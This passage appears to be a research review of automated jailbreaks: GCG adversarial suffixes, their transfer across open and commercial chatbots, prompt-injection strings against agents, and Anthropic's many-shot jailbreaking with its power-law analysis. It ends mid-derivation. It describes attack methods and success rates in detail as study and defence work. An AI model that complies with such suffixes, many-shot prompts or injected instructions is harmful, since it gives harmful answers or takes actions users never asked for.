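The exact-string tests are the best evidence that GCG searches better than AutoPrompt. GCG got Vicuna to output 88% of the target strings and Llama 2 to output 57%, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Each figure comes from 100 separate searches, and scoring them requires no judge because success means the output matches the target string.

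On harmful behaviours, GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt depended on the model. AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG on Vicuna and tied with it at 98% on the new behaviours. So by July 2023, a method from 2020 could jailbreak Vicuna, given the right target and enough computation. On Llama 2, GCG was moderately ahead when each behaviour had its own suffix (56% against 45%) and far ahead with a single suffix for all behaviours (84% against 35%). The last two figures come from one suffix each, so luck in the search could account for some of the gap.

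Oddly, on Llama 2 a single suffix for all requests worked better than suffixes tailored to each one. Zou and colleagues don't explain why. A search on a single request may end with a suffix that produces only the opening, while a suffix that has to work on 25 requests has to do something more general.

The new behaviours were similar to the old ones, though. The researchers wrote 50 by hand and had an uncensored version of Vicuna generate more from samples of five. Of the 15 behaviours printed as examples in the paper, two are requests for help with identity theft and two are requests for a computer virus. A suffix that works on one request in such a pair will probably work on the other, so the 98% and 84% figures may overstate how well these suffixes would work on a more varied set.

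### The change from AutoPrompt

At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position and looks for the best replacement there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" and name no other difference between the two search procedures.

The five-word example shows why this can matter. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position, it would have reached "king rain", with a loss of 4.4, and never evaluated "rain king". Over hundreds of steps, it will pick many positions that have no good replacement at the time, while GCG can change whichever position lowers the loss most.

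At each step, GCG and AutoPrompt both computed exact scores for 512 candidates, using a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. But AutoPrompt changes only one position per step, which allows only 256 different swaps, so at least half of its 512 scores must have been repeats. Some of GCG's advantage may therefore come from trying more distinct candidates. A comparison with a longer shortlist for AutoPrompt would have shown how much.

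The comparison also leaves out ARCA, a method by Jones and colleagues that had done best in tests by Carlini and colleagues a month earlier. ARCA averages the gradient estimate over several possible tokens instead of using only the current one. Zou and colleagues thought a version of ARCA that considered all positions would probably improve on GCG, but kept to the simpler method.

GBDA and PEZ optimize continuous quantities instead of swapping tokens, and choose the final tokens only at the end. GBDA, by Guo and colleagues, gives each position a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It feeds the network the corresponding blend of embeddings, adjusts the probabilities by ordinary gradient descent, and finally draws tokens from them. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes PEZ, which keeps an embedding for each position that need not match any real token.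 PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest real token, uses it to update the continuous embedding, and outputs the nearest tokens at the end.

GBDA and PEZ both work well on the problems they were designed for. GBDA cut the accuracy of a GPT-2 classifier on Yelp reviews from 97.8% to 2.9%, and PEZ finds short captions from which an image generator can recreate a picture. In the AdvBench comparison, neither produced a single exact string, even though each got 16 random starts per string and the researchers kept the best result. Fooling a classifier only requires pushing the input across a boundary, and matching a picture only requires coming close. Producing an exact string of 16 tokens requires every token to be correct, so a small error in converting an approximation back to real tokens makes the attempt fail.

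Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had done this before because earlier researchers had been thinking about classifiers. Adding junk text to a film review may change what the review means, so a wrong label afterwards proves little. But a chatbot should never give a harmful answer, whatever junk is added to the prompt.

### Readable fragments in the gibberish

A typical suffix is mostly a jumble of word pieces, punctuation and scraps of computer code. Jain and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text's tokens. On the five open models they tested, nearly every prompt with a suffix had a higher perplexity than any plain AdvBench request.

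Yet some suffixes contain readable phrases. Zou and colleagues describe one that includes a polite request to restate the first sentence and put "Sure" with it, which is close to the response the search was designed to elicit. The search started from placeholders and its loss didn't reward readable text, but it still produced a rough version of a trick people already used by hand, asking the model for an agreeable opening.

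This suggests that suffixes work partly as instructions, through the ability to follow directions that makes a chatbot useful. If so, they have less in common with the invisible changes that fool image classifiers, and it is less surprising that some of them also worked on commercial chatbots. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers show only a few fragments, and another one, about grammar and a colon, has no such obvious meaning. They had the impression that suffixes become more readable when the search covers more requests and models, but they call this anecdotal. The readable part also cannot fully explain why suffixes work, since on most of the models they tested, a plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's" worked much less often than a suffix.

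Later researchers studied optimised gibberish more systematically, mostly on harmless text. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find garbled prompts that have the same effect on a model as an ordinary sentence. They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. A single token usually mattered far more than the rest. Most of the influential tokens were nouns and punctuation marks, as in the ordinary sentences. For example, the garbled version of a sentence about a boy called Tom playing in the grass mentions a goat, bananas and dancers, but it also contains "Tom" and depends mostly on its final full stop. The garbled prompts also used tokens that are rarer in the training data, perhaps because models learn less stable responses to them.

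The other tokens matter too. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar test in which the researchers replaced tokens with an "unknown" marker. They had expected only a few tokens to be important and many to be unnecessary. Instead, replacing a token generally did more damage in a garbled prompt than in the natural prompt it imitated. The two results are partly compatible, since one token can dominate a prompt while the others still matter more than the words of an ordinary sentence do.

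*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) makes the strongest case that such text carries meaning. The researchers rewrote the instructions in a small fine-tuning dataset as garbled equivalents and trained three open models on them. These models won between 47% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons with the same models trained on the original instructions, so they had learned about as much from the garbled versions. The paper explains that a model filters out the irrelevant tokens and infers the meaning from the rest. However, the researchers designed these instructions to preserve meaning, whereas a jailbreak suffix only has to make the model begin its response in a particular way.

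More readable prompts may also transfer better between models. Wen and colleagues optimised prompts for classifying text and found that these prompts carried over to other models better when the search also rewarded fluent language.

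## July 2023 to 2026: how far suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues tested transfer with three suffixes. They made two on both Vicuna models, using different random seeds, and the third on both Vicunas and two Guanaco models. From each run they kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models, so the choice didn't depend on how well it worked on other models. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests.

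The best of the three suffixes succeeded on nearly every request on several open models not used in the search. It did much worse on ChatGLM-6B. On Pythia-12B, a plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" worked just as well, so the gibberish suffix had no advantage there.

### The results on commercial models

The table gives the share of the 388 requests that succeeded on two OpenAI models, two Anthropic models and Google's PaLM 2. "Claude 1" refers to Claude Instant.

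| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
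| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the last row, which has the most generous counting rule. A request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if all three joined together did. The row for the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix is easier to interpret, because it describes a single string that the researchers chose before testing it on these models. That string worked on between 1.8% and 47.4% of requests. The row above it reports only the better of two suffixes.

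Counting a request as a success if any suffix worked raised the rates to 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. If the suffixes had succeeded independently, the individual rates in the table would have produced about 93% and 65%, even without the weaker Vicuna suffix, so the suffixes tended to fail on the same requests. On GPT-3.5, most of the rise came from the joined suffix, which reached 79.6% by itself. The joined suffix did worse than the shorter ones on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

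The attacker had an extra advantage with PaLM 2. The researchers ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at temperature zero and took one answer per prompt. With PaLM 2, they kept the default randomness, drew eight answers and counted a success if any complied. The 31.7% success rate for the Vicuna suffix could mean that as few as 4% of individual answers complied, if each success came from only one answer in eight. In the last row, a request could get up to 32 answers. Plain requests never succeeded on PaLM 2, so the suffixes clearly had some effect, but the effect on a typical answer may have been small.

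The paper gives inconsistent figures for its main result. Its introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later summary gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the table has 86.6% and 46.9%. All three give 66% for PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The table is the safest to use because it breaks the results down by method.

Some of the paper's successes also involved manual work. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The harmful Claude 2 answer printed in the paper as an example needed a hand-written preliminary step. A determined user could evidently do better than the automatic suffixes alone, but these successes don't measure how well a suffix transfers.

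Even so, the single-suffix results are hard to dismiss. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the plain requests and 47.4% of those with the suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco. Each request got one answer, generated without randomness. The comparison didn't include random strings of the same length, which would have shown how much any odd addition weakens refusals, but that effect seems unlikely to account for most of such a large gap.

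### Doubts in the original paper

Vicuna learned to chat from conversations with ChatGPT. In research on image classifiers, attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between independently trained models. Zou and colleagues therefore suspected that their high success rates against GPT-3.5 came partly from Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations. They suggested checking this by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4, and later researchers tested it causally.

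The table fits this explanation only in part. GPT-3.5 had the highest success rates in the last three rows, as expected if imitation matters. But the better Vicuna suffix worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nearly as often on PaLM 2, a model from another company. Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT may have helped the attack on OpenAI's models, but it can't easily explain the successes on the others.

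The researchers also made suffixes using LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. These suffixes had a higher average success rate on a set of commercial models than those from the other sources in the comparison. The average can't show whether they worked better on Claude, as the imitation account predicts, or on unrelated models.

Newer models seemed to resist better. Claude 2 complied with only about 8 of the 388 requests under the most generous rule, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the last row. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this was evidence against the prediction that such attacks would keep working on any model with safety training. They also thought the trend could be misleading, because Vicuna imitates GPT-3.5.

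Anthropic's chat interface appeared to screen messages before they reached Claude, and sometimes returned no answer. Its API had no such filter. The researchers set Claude's temperature to zero, which chat interfaces don't normally allow, so they may have run the 388-request test through the API, without the filter. If so, the low figure for Claude 2 reflects the model itself.

The transfer figures in the table are probably too low, because the suffixes had been through all 500 steps of the search. During the search on four models, the success rate on commercial models rose in the first half, while the loss was falling quickly, then fell in the second half as the loss levelled off. The suffix was apparently adapting to peculiarities of the source models. Earlier versions might have transferred better, but an attacker would have to try them on the target to find out which.

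### Disclosure

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected their printed examples to stop working. They left the complete suffixes out of the main text but released the code for finding new ones. They argued that any dedicated team could have found the method, since its parts were already public. They also argued that publication would add little harm because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They expected the risk to grow once language models began to take actions by themselves.

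Disclosure made the results on commercial models harder to check. If a suffix fails on a chatbot months later, an outsider can't tell whether the company trained the model against it or blocked the string, or whether the suffix never transferred well. Open models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

### The 2024 retest

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (April 2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy retested suffixes, which they call "triggers", on 13 open models. Their title uses "universal" for a suffix that works on many models, whereas Zou and colleagues used it for one that works on many requests.

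They repeated the search on three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each set they made three suffixes and let each search run for up to 24 hours. They made three changes that should give a more reliable result:

- They took their requests from a less repetitive selection of 50. In the original AdvBench, 25 requests contain the word "bomb".
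- They scored answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful text, instead of checking for refusal phrases.
- They subtracted the success rate of the plain requests from the rate with the suffix. A model that would have answered anyway therefore adds nothing to the score.

They also tried the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search, which is easier than trying them on new ones.

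Transfer was still uneven. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on the open model MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, the average gain was zero. Zou and colleagues had listed Llama 2 among the models their suffixes broke, and the change of judge may explain part of the discrepancy.

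Llama 2, Gemma and Starling were all trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other models had learned only by imitating example answers. Meade and colleagues concluded that preference optimisation makes a model much harder to attack with suffixes. OpenChat-3.5 was an exception, as it had no such training but also resisted transfer.

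The researchers also tested whether the resistant models share a weakness that Vicuna lacks. They ran the search on the six preference-optimised models, singly and in three pairs, again making three suffixes each time. No model or pair produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model didn't work reliably on the 13-billion-weight version, or the other way round, even though the same company had released both.

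Much of this surprising result reflects a failure of the search, and a suffix that doesn't work on its own source model provides little evidence about transfer. On the larger Llama 2 model, suffixes optimised for that model raised the success rate by an average of only four percentage points. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on both Llama 2 models got no harmful answers from either.

### Refusing is easier to copy than resistance

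Meade and colleagues then looked at models that had learned to refuse from examples alone. They trained one by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, on answers from Llama 2's chat version. On five sets of harmful requests, their model was almost as safe as the chat version, giving harmful answers 0.2% of the time while the chat version gave none.

The suffix search reached high success rates on the copy within the first few steps, but made slow and unreliable progress on the original. It also succeeded quickly on another model that had learned from a few hundred safety examples and gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plain requests. How often a model refuses direct requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attack.

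Suffixes that worked on these models also worked on many requests they had not been optimised on. The researchers optimised them on 25 AdvBench requests, then tried them on requests for hate speech, controversial topics and other subjects far from the originals. The suffixes remained effective on most of these sets, though less so on one drawn from Anthropic's safety data. They were universal in the original sense, even though they often failed on other models.

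It is less clear that preference optimisation itself makes the difference. Meta and Google probably put far more safety work into Llama 2 and Gemma than the developers of small imitation models put into theirs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of suffixes to it. They found little transfer to GPT-4, and gave the results for commercial models little weight because OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime.

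### How far the two papers disagree

Meade and colleagues conclude that the results of their retest refute earlier claims of reliable transfer, but they "do not claim non-existence" of suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models. They call finding suffixes unreliable if most runs of the search fail to produce a good one, and transfer inconsistent if suffixes from one set of source models fail on most other models. They later gave the paper a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

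Both papers can be right, because Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer and the retest showed that a typical run doesn't produce one. An attacker who can try many strings needs only one that works, so a method that succeeds in one run out of ten is still dangerous. But the nine failures are also important evidence for anyone who wants to know whether language models share a weakness.

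GCG's results vary widely even on the model used to find the suffix, which makes failures to transfer harder to interpret. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%, and attributes the spread to the method's randomness. In the paper's own tests, GCG did hardly better than plain requests on Gemma and Llama 3.1, perhaps because of the rule for stopping the search early, or because developers have trained newer models to withstand well-known attacks.

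The evidence on Starling conflicts. Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to it, but Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, report that suffixes optimised on several models together succeeded on 74.5% of test requests with an earlier version. They used different requests and a different judge, and they didn't subtract the requests that Starling would have answered anyway. These differences might account for much of the gap, but the gap is too wide to describe Starling simply as robust.

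Liu and colleagues also found a weaker kind of transfer. They prepared a suffix on one model, then used it as the starting point for a search on another. On Llama 2, a standard search succeeded on 19.5% of test requests. When the search started from a suffix prepared on one of three other models, with the same total number of steps, it succeeded on 25.2% to 29.6%. Suffixes that work on different models may therefore resemble each other even when the same string doesn't work on both.

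Part of this improvement probably comes from searching in two stages rather than from anything the models share, since preparing the suffix on Llama 2 itself gave 39.0%. On Mistral, starting points from other models sometimes made the result worse. The method also needs the target's weights, so it cannot be used to attack a closed chatbot.

Other evidence suggests that a suffix can depend closely on a particular set of weights. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes transferred much less between an open model and a version fine-tuned by training only a small number of added weights. But the fine-tuned models came from research on defending against suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning might reduce transfer less.

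Researchers still describe the evidence differently. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which investigates when and why transfer occurs, calls it surprising but "empirically well-established". That is a fair description of what can happen, but it would overstate the chance that a new suffix transfers to a new model with strong safety training.

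### From one request to another

Suffixes have transferred more reliably between requests than between models, but transfer between requests also varies widely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analyses more than 1,000 suffixes for Google's Gemma 2, each optimised on a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of other harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Universality is therefore a matter of degree, and a study that tests only a few suffixes could easily pick unusually strong or weak ones.

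*AnchorRep* (2026) found more transfer on Mistral-7B. It tested each suffix on 29 requests that the suffix had not been optimised for. The best suffix, optimised for a single request about attacking databases, worked on 93.1% of them. Suffixes often transferred better to a different category of request than within their own, which is hard to explain if they work by exploiting the subject matter.

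The best suffix also had a fairly high loss of 2.04, and did better than others with much lower losses. This agrees with the earlier finding that long optimisation can reduce transfer between models. Even suffixes from ten steps of search worked on 30% of new requests. Ten steps can change the starting string in at most ten places, so Mistral might have answered some of that 30% anyway.

How much suffixes transferred between requests depended strongly on the model. *AnchorRep* suggests that universal suffixes result from insufficient safety training and are not a fundamental property of this type of neural network. The retest supports this, since universal suffixes were easy to find on the models with the lightest safety training. But Zou and colleagues had found one for Llama 2 that worked on 84% of new requests, so more thorough training seems to make such suffixes rarer but not impossible.

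### Tests on newer commercial models

By 2026, suffixes from open models worked much less often on newer commercial models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 19 attacks using 100 harmful requests. They gave plain requests the same number of tries as each attack in a category, which deals with the counting problem in the 2023 table. The table shows their results for suffixes and for SeqBreak, a template that disguises the request.

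| Attack | Tries | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 100% | 42% | 40% | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Plain request | 15 | 83% | 7% | 22% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| SeqBreak | 36 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| Plain request | 36 | 94% | 9% | 26% | 63% | 8% | 6% |

On GPT-3.5, the suffixes still worked on almost every request three years after the original paper, but more than half of the plain requests also succeeded within 15 tries. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on eight more requests than plain repetition did, and luck could explain some of that small difference. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did slightly worse than no attack.

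Some other jailbreaks still worked on these models. SeqBreak succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another attack, which like GCG is prepared on a source model, succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 but only 2% of requests to Llama 2. Well-known role-play scripts almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, which Luo and Han attribute to safety training against those scripts. Developers may have dealt with suffixes in a similar way. If so, the decline of suffix transfer would show that developers can suppress a known type of attack while leaving models open to others.

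Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, show more clearly where transfer stops. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent take an action the user never asked for. They used GCG to find the strings, although the goal differs from getting past a refusal. They could check whether the agent had carried out the action, so their results don't depend on a judge's opinion of the answer.

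They made the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested them on larger models, using only tasks and runs that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

| Target model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
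| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, strings made on a model with 4 billion weights often worked on one with 235 billion. They almost always failed on models from other companies. Size alone can't explain this, so how the developers trained the models probably matters more. Strings made for many tasks did worse on the source model but better on the other Qwen models, which supports the idea that optimising on many examples filters out tricks that work on only one model.

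GPT-5 was still vulnerable to other attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used a second language model to write and revise readable injections against GPT-5 directly, about 5% of attempts succeeded. When they ran the best version of this attack four separate times, at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results describe the commercial models of 2025.

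Attacks may also transfer better from robust models to vulnerable ones than in the other direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. The researchers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

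Selection explains some of this, because an attack that gets past a well-defended model is bound to be a strong one. But the pattern also bears on the 2023 experiment, in which Zou and colleagues had to transfer attacks from small, lightly trained models to commercial ones. In the competition, attacks hardly transferred at all in that direction. If suffixes behave similarly, the other models may still have many weaknesses in common even though suffixes fail on the newest ones.

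The summary of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview from September 2026, mentions jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open models to frontier systems. This most likely refers to the 2023 result rather than to a new test on current models. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Zou, and the summary names no other study and gives no date for the finding.

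Suffixes can still transfer to commercial models when the aim is something those models haven't learned to refuse. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) used GCG to find suffixes that make a model think for longer than it needs to, which raises the cost of running it. They optimised the suffixes on two small open models, one built on LLaMA and one on Qwen, and added them to school mathematics problems. The suffixes optimised on the Qwen model lengthened the average output of OpenAI's o1-mini from 456 to 1,103 tokens, and o3-mini's from 386 to 982. The answers stayed about as accurate as before.

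The LLaMA suffixes also lengthened the output of both OpenAI models, but slightly shortened that of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Si and colleagues suggest that for a suffix to transfer, the source and target need to split text into the same tokens, as Qwen and those two models do. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen suffixes had their largest proportional effect on OpenAI's models. The test on commercial models had no random suffixes for comparison, although random suffixes had little effect on the source models in most cases. If the effect is real, models from different companies can still respond alike to the same optimised string, and safety training may be what keeps such strings from producing harmful answers.

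## April 2024: many-shot jailbreaking and its power law

In April 2024, Anthropic described a jailbreak that needs no gradients or search. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that a model often answers a harmful request if the prompt first shows an assistant answering a few hundred other harmful requests.

### How the attack works

The attacker invents a conversation in which a user makes many requests that a chatbot would normally refuse, and an assistant answers them all. The attacker then adds the real request at the end and sends the whole conversation to the model as a single prompt. Each invented exchange is one example, or "shot". For the chatbot that must not spoil detective novels, the prompt might contain 200 exchanges in which an assistant names the murderer in different novels, followed by a question about a novel not yet mentioned.

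Other researchers had already tried this with a handful of examples, and longer context windows made it possible to use hundreds. At the start of 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers. By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens or more, and the paper itself cites a figure of 10 million from Google's report on Gemini 1.5. The longest prompts in Anthropic's main test ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, about 17 times the typical window of early 2023.

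The researchers had the examples written by a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The basic attack works only through a developer interface, because chat websites don't let users insert a made-up conversation history.

Anthropic briefed other AI developers before publishing and had already put some mitigations in place. It argued that others would probably discover such a simple attack soon, and that it was better to deal with it before models could do catastrophic harm.

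### Results on Claude 2.0

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, the model that had resisted almost every suffix in 2023. The main test used four categories of requests that break the usage policies of large AI companies. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
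| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled answers. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers, so the rates of around 1% in the first two rows may be entirely due to judging errors. The rise in the later rows is far too large for such errors to explain.

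Anil and colleagues found no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. In three of the categories, the rate still rose by 10 to 21 percentage points between 128 and 205 examples. For discrimination it rose by only three points, which could be chance or the start of a plateau.

The number of examples the attack needs depends heavily on the behaviour. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" sums up its results too simply when it says that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. With 205 examples, the most in the table, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to 61% of the violent or hateful requests. In a test where the examples show an assistant insulting users who ask harmless questions, about 8 examples were enough for Claude 2.0 to reply with insults more than half the time, and it took 256 to pass 90%.

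Some members of the original team separately repeated the test with their own code, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They call this an "unofficial attempt" at replication. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best of the other attacks that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded on 2%. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks raised the rate to about 40%. The examples came from answers that other models had given during earlier HarmBench tests, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's unreleased model.

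### Other companies' models

The paper also reports success on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but in a much narrower test. The researchers asked these models yes-or-no questions designed to detect psychopathic traits. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. The examples in the prompt give the answers a psychopath would. For half of the statements the psychopathic answer is "no", so a model can't do well by always answering "yes".

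About 128 examples were enough to make all the models give the psychopathic answer nearly every time, so the effect isn't peculiar to Anthropic's training. But the paper reports tests of harmful instructions only on Claude 2.0, so these results don't show that GPT-4 would have explained how to commit a crime. Saying "yes" to an unpleasant statement is also a smaller step than writing a page of dangerous advice.

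Llama 2 could take only 4,096 tokens, which leaves 32 for each of 128 exchanges, so its result may come from fewer examples than the others'. The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window and a November 2023 preview of GPT-4. They left out Google's models because they couldn't get the probabilities they needed.

### The power law

The researchers also measured how likely each model was to give a particular harmful response. The negative log-likelihood of that response, averaged over many requests, followed a power law in the number of examples:

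$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\text{ examples})\right] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K.$$

On the left, $P$ is the probability the model gives to the response after a prompt with $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and choices of examples. On the right, $C$ sets the height of the curve and the exponent $\alpha$ sets its steepness. The new term, $K$, is a floor that the curve approaches as $n$ grows. Unless $K$ is zero, the line on log-log axes eventually levels off.

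In the following invented example, $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, so the value halves each time the number of examples goes up fourfold.

| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 nats | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 nats | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 nats | 14% |
| 64 | 1 nat | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 nats | 61% |

With a floor of $K=1$, 256 examples would give 1.5 nats, or a probability of 22%, and the probability could not exceed 37% however long the prompt.

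The law can help developers predict a risk before any attack succeeds. Suppose a developer tries 50 requests with one example in the prompt. Probably none of them gets the harmful response, but the developer can still measure that response's negative log-likelihood, which is 8 nats with one example, 5.7 with two and 4 with four. These points lie on a straight line on log-log axes, and extending the line to 256 examples gives a probability of 61%. This forecast assumes that the line stays straight, and measurements at small $n$ can't rule out that the negative log-likelihood stops falling at larger $n$.

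These measurements take little compute because a model processing a prompt with 100 examples computes the probability of every answer given the exchanges before it, so one pass yields a measurement at each length.

Converting the average negative log-likelihood into a success rate can give the wrong figure. If a model would give the harmful response to one request with a probability of 1% and to another with certainty, the average is 2.3 nats, which converts to 10%, although the average probability is about 50%. The conversion fails completely for long answers, because any particular paragraph is extremely improbable even from a model that complies every time. The values for the four categories of harmful request were in the hundreds of nats, and only their downward trend is informative about risk.

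The evidence for a power law is also stronger in some tests than in others. On the psychopathy questions, the negative log-likelihood fell by several orders of magnitude, and the curves became straight only once there were enough examples. On the four categories of harmful request, it fell by less than a third, and many smooth curves look straight over such a short range. The paper has no error bars. Anil and colleagues also found that a slightly different formula, $C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}+K$, fits better when there are few examples. The constant $n_c$ keeps the value finite for a prompt with no examples, where the simple law gives infinity.

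Outsiders couldn't repeat most of the work because it used Anthropic's own models and data, but *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of power law for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model.

### Evidence that this is ordinary in-context learning

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack uses the same mechanism that lets a model learn a translation task from a few word pairs. To check, they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six harmless tests, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also followed power laws in the number of examples.

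Changes to the prompt's format support the same conclusion. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the curve shifted up or down but its slope hardly changed. In another test, they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, and examined the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. Within the first few exchanges, the activations at "orange" came to resemble those at the normal assistant label. So the model was working out from the prompt alone who was speaking, which is a clear example of in-context learning.

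The paper also offers a simplified model of how a power law could arise. It builds on induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier point in the text resembling the current one and copy what came next. Given "snow: white, grass: green, coal:", such a component can help to produce a colour. The simplified version works in three steps:

1. Early layers of the network condense each example into a list of numbers, $v_i$, stored at the example's last token.
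2. One component averages these lists over all $n$ examples, giving $h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$.
3. Later layers use this average, along with the final request, to produce the response.

With few examples, the average depends on which ones happen to be in the prompt. As $n$ grows, it settles towards a fixed value, and its typical distance from that value shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Deviations in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation. What remains depends on their square, which shrinks like $1/n$, so the probability of a harmful response approaches its limit as

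$$p_n \approx p_\infty + \frac{A}{n},$$

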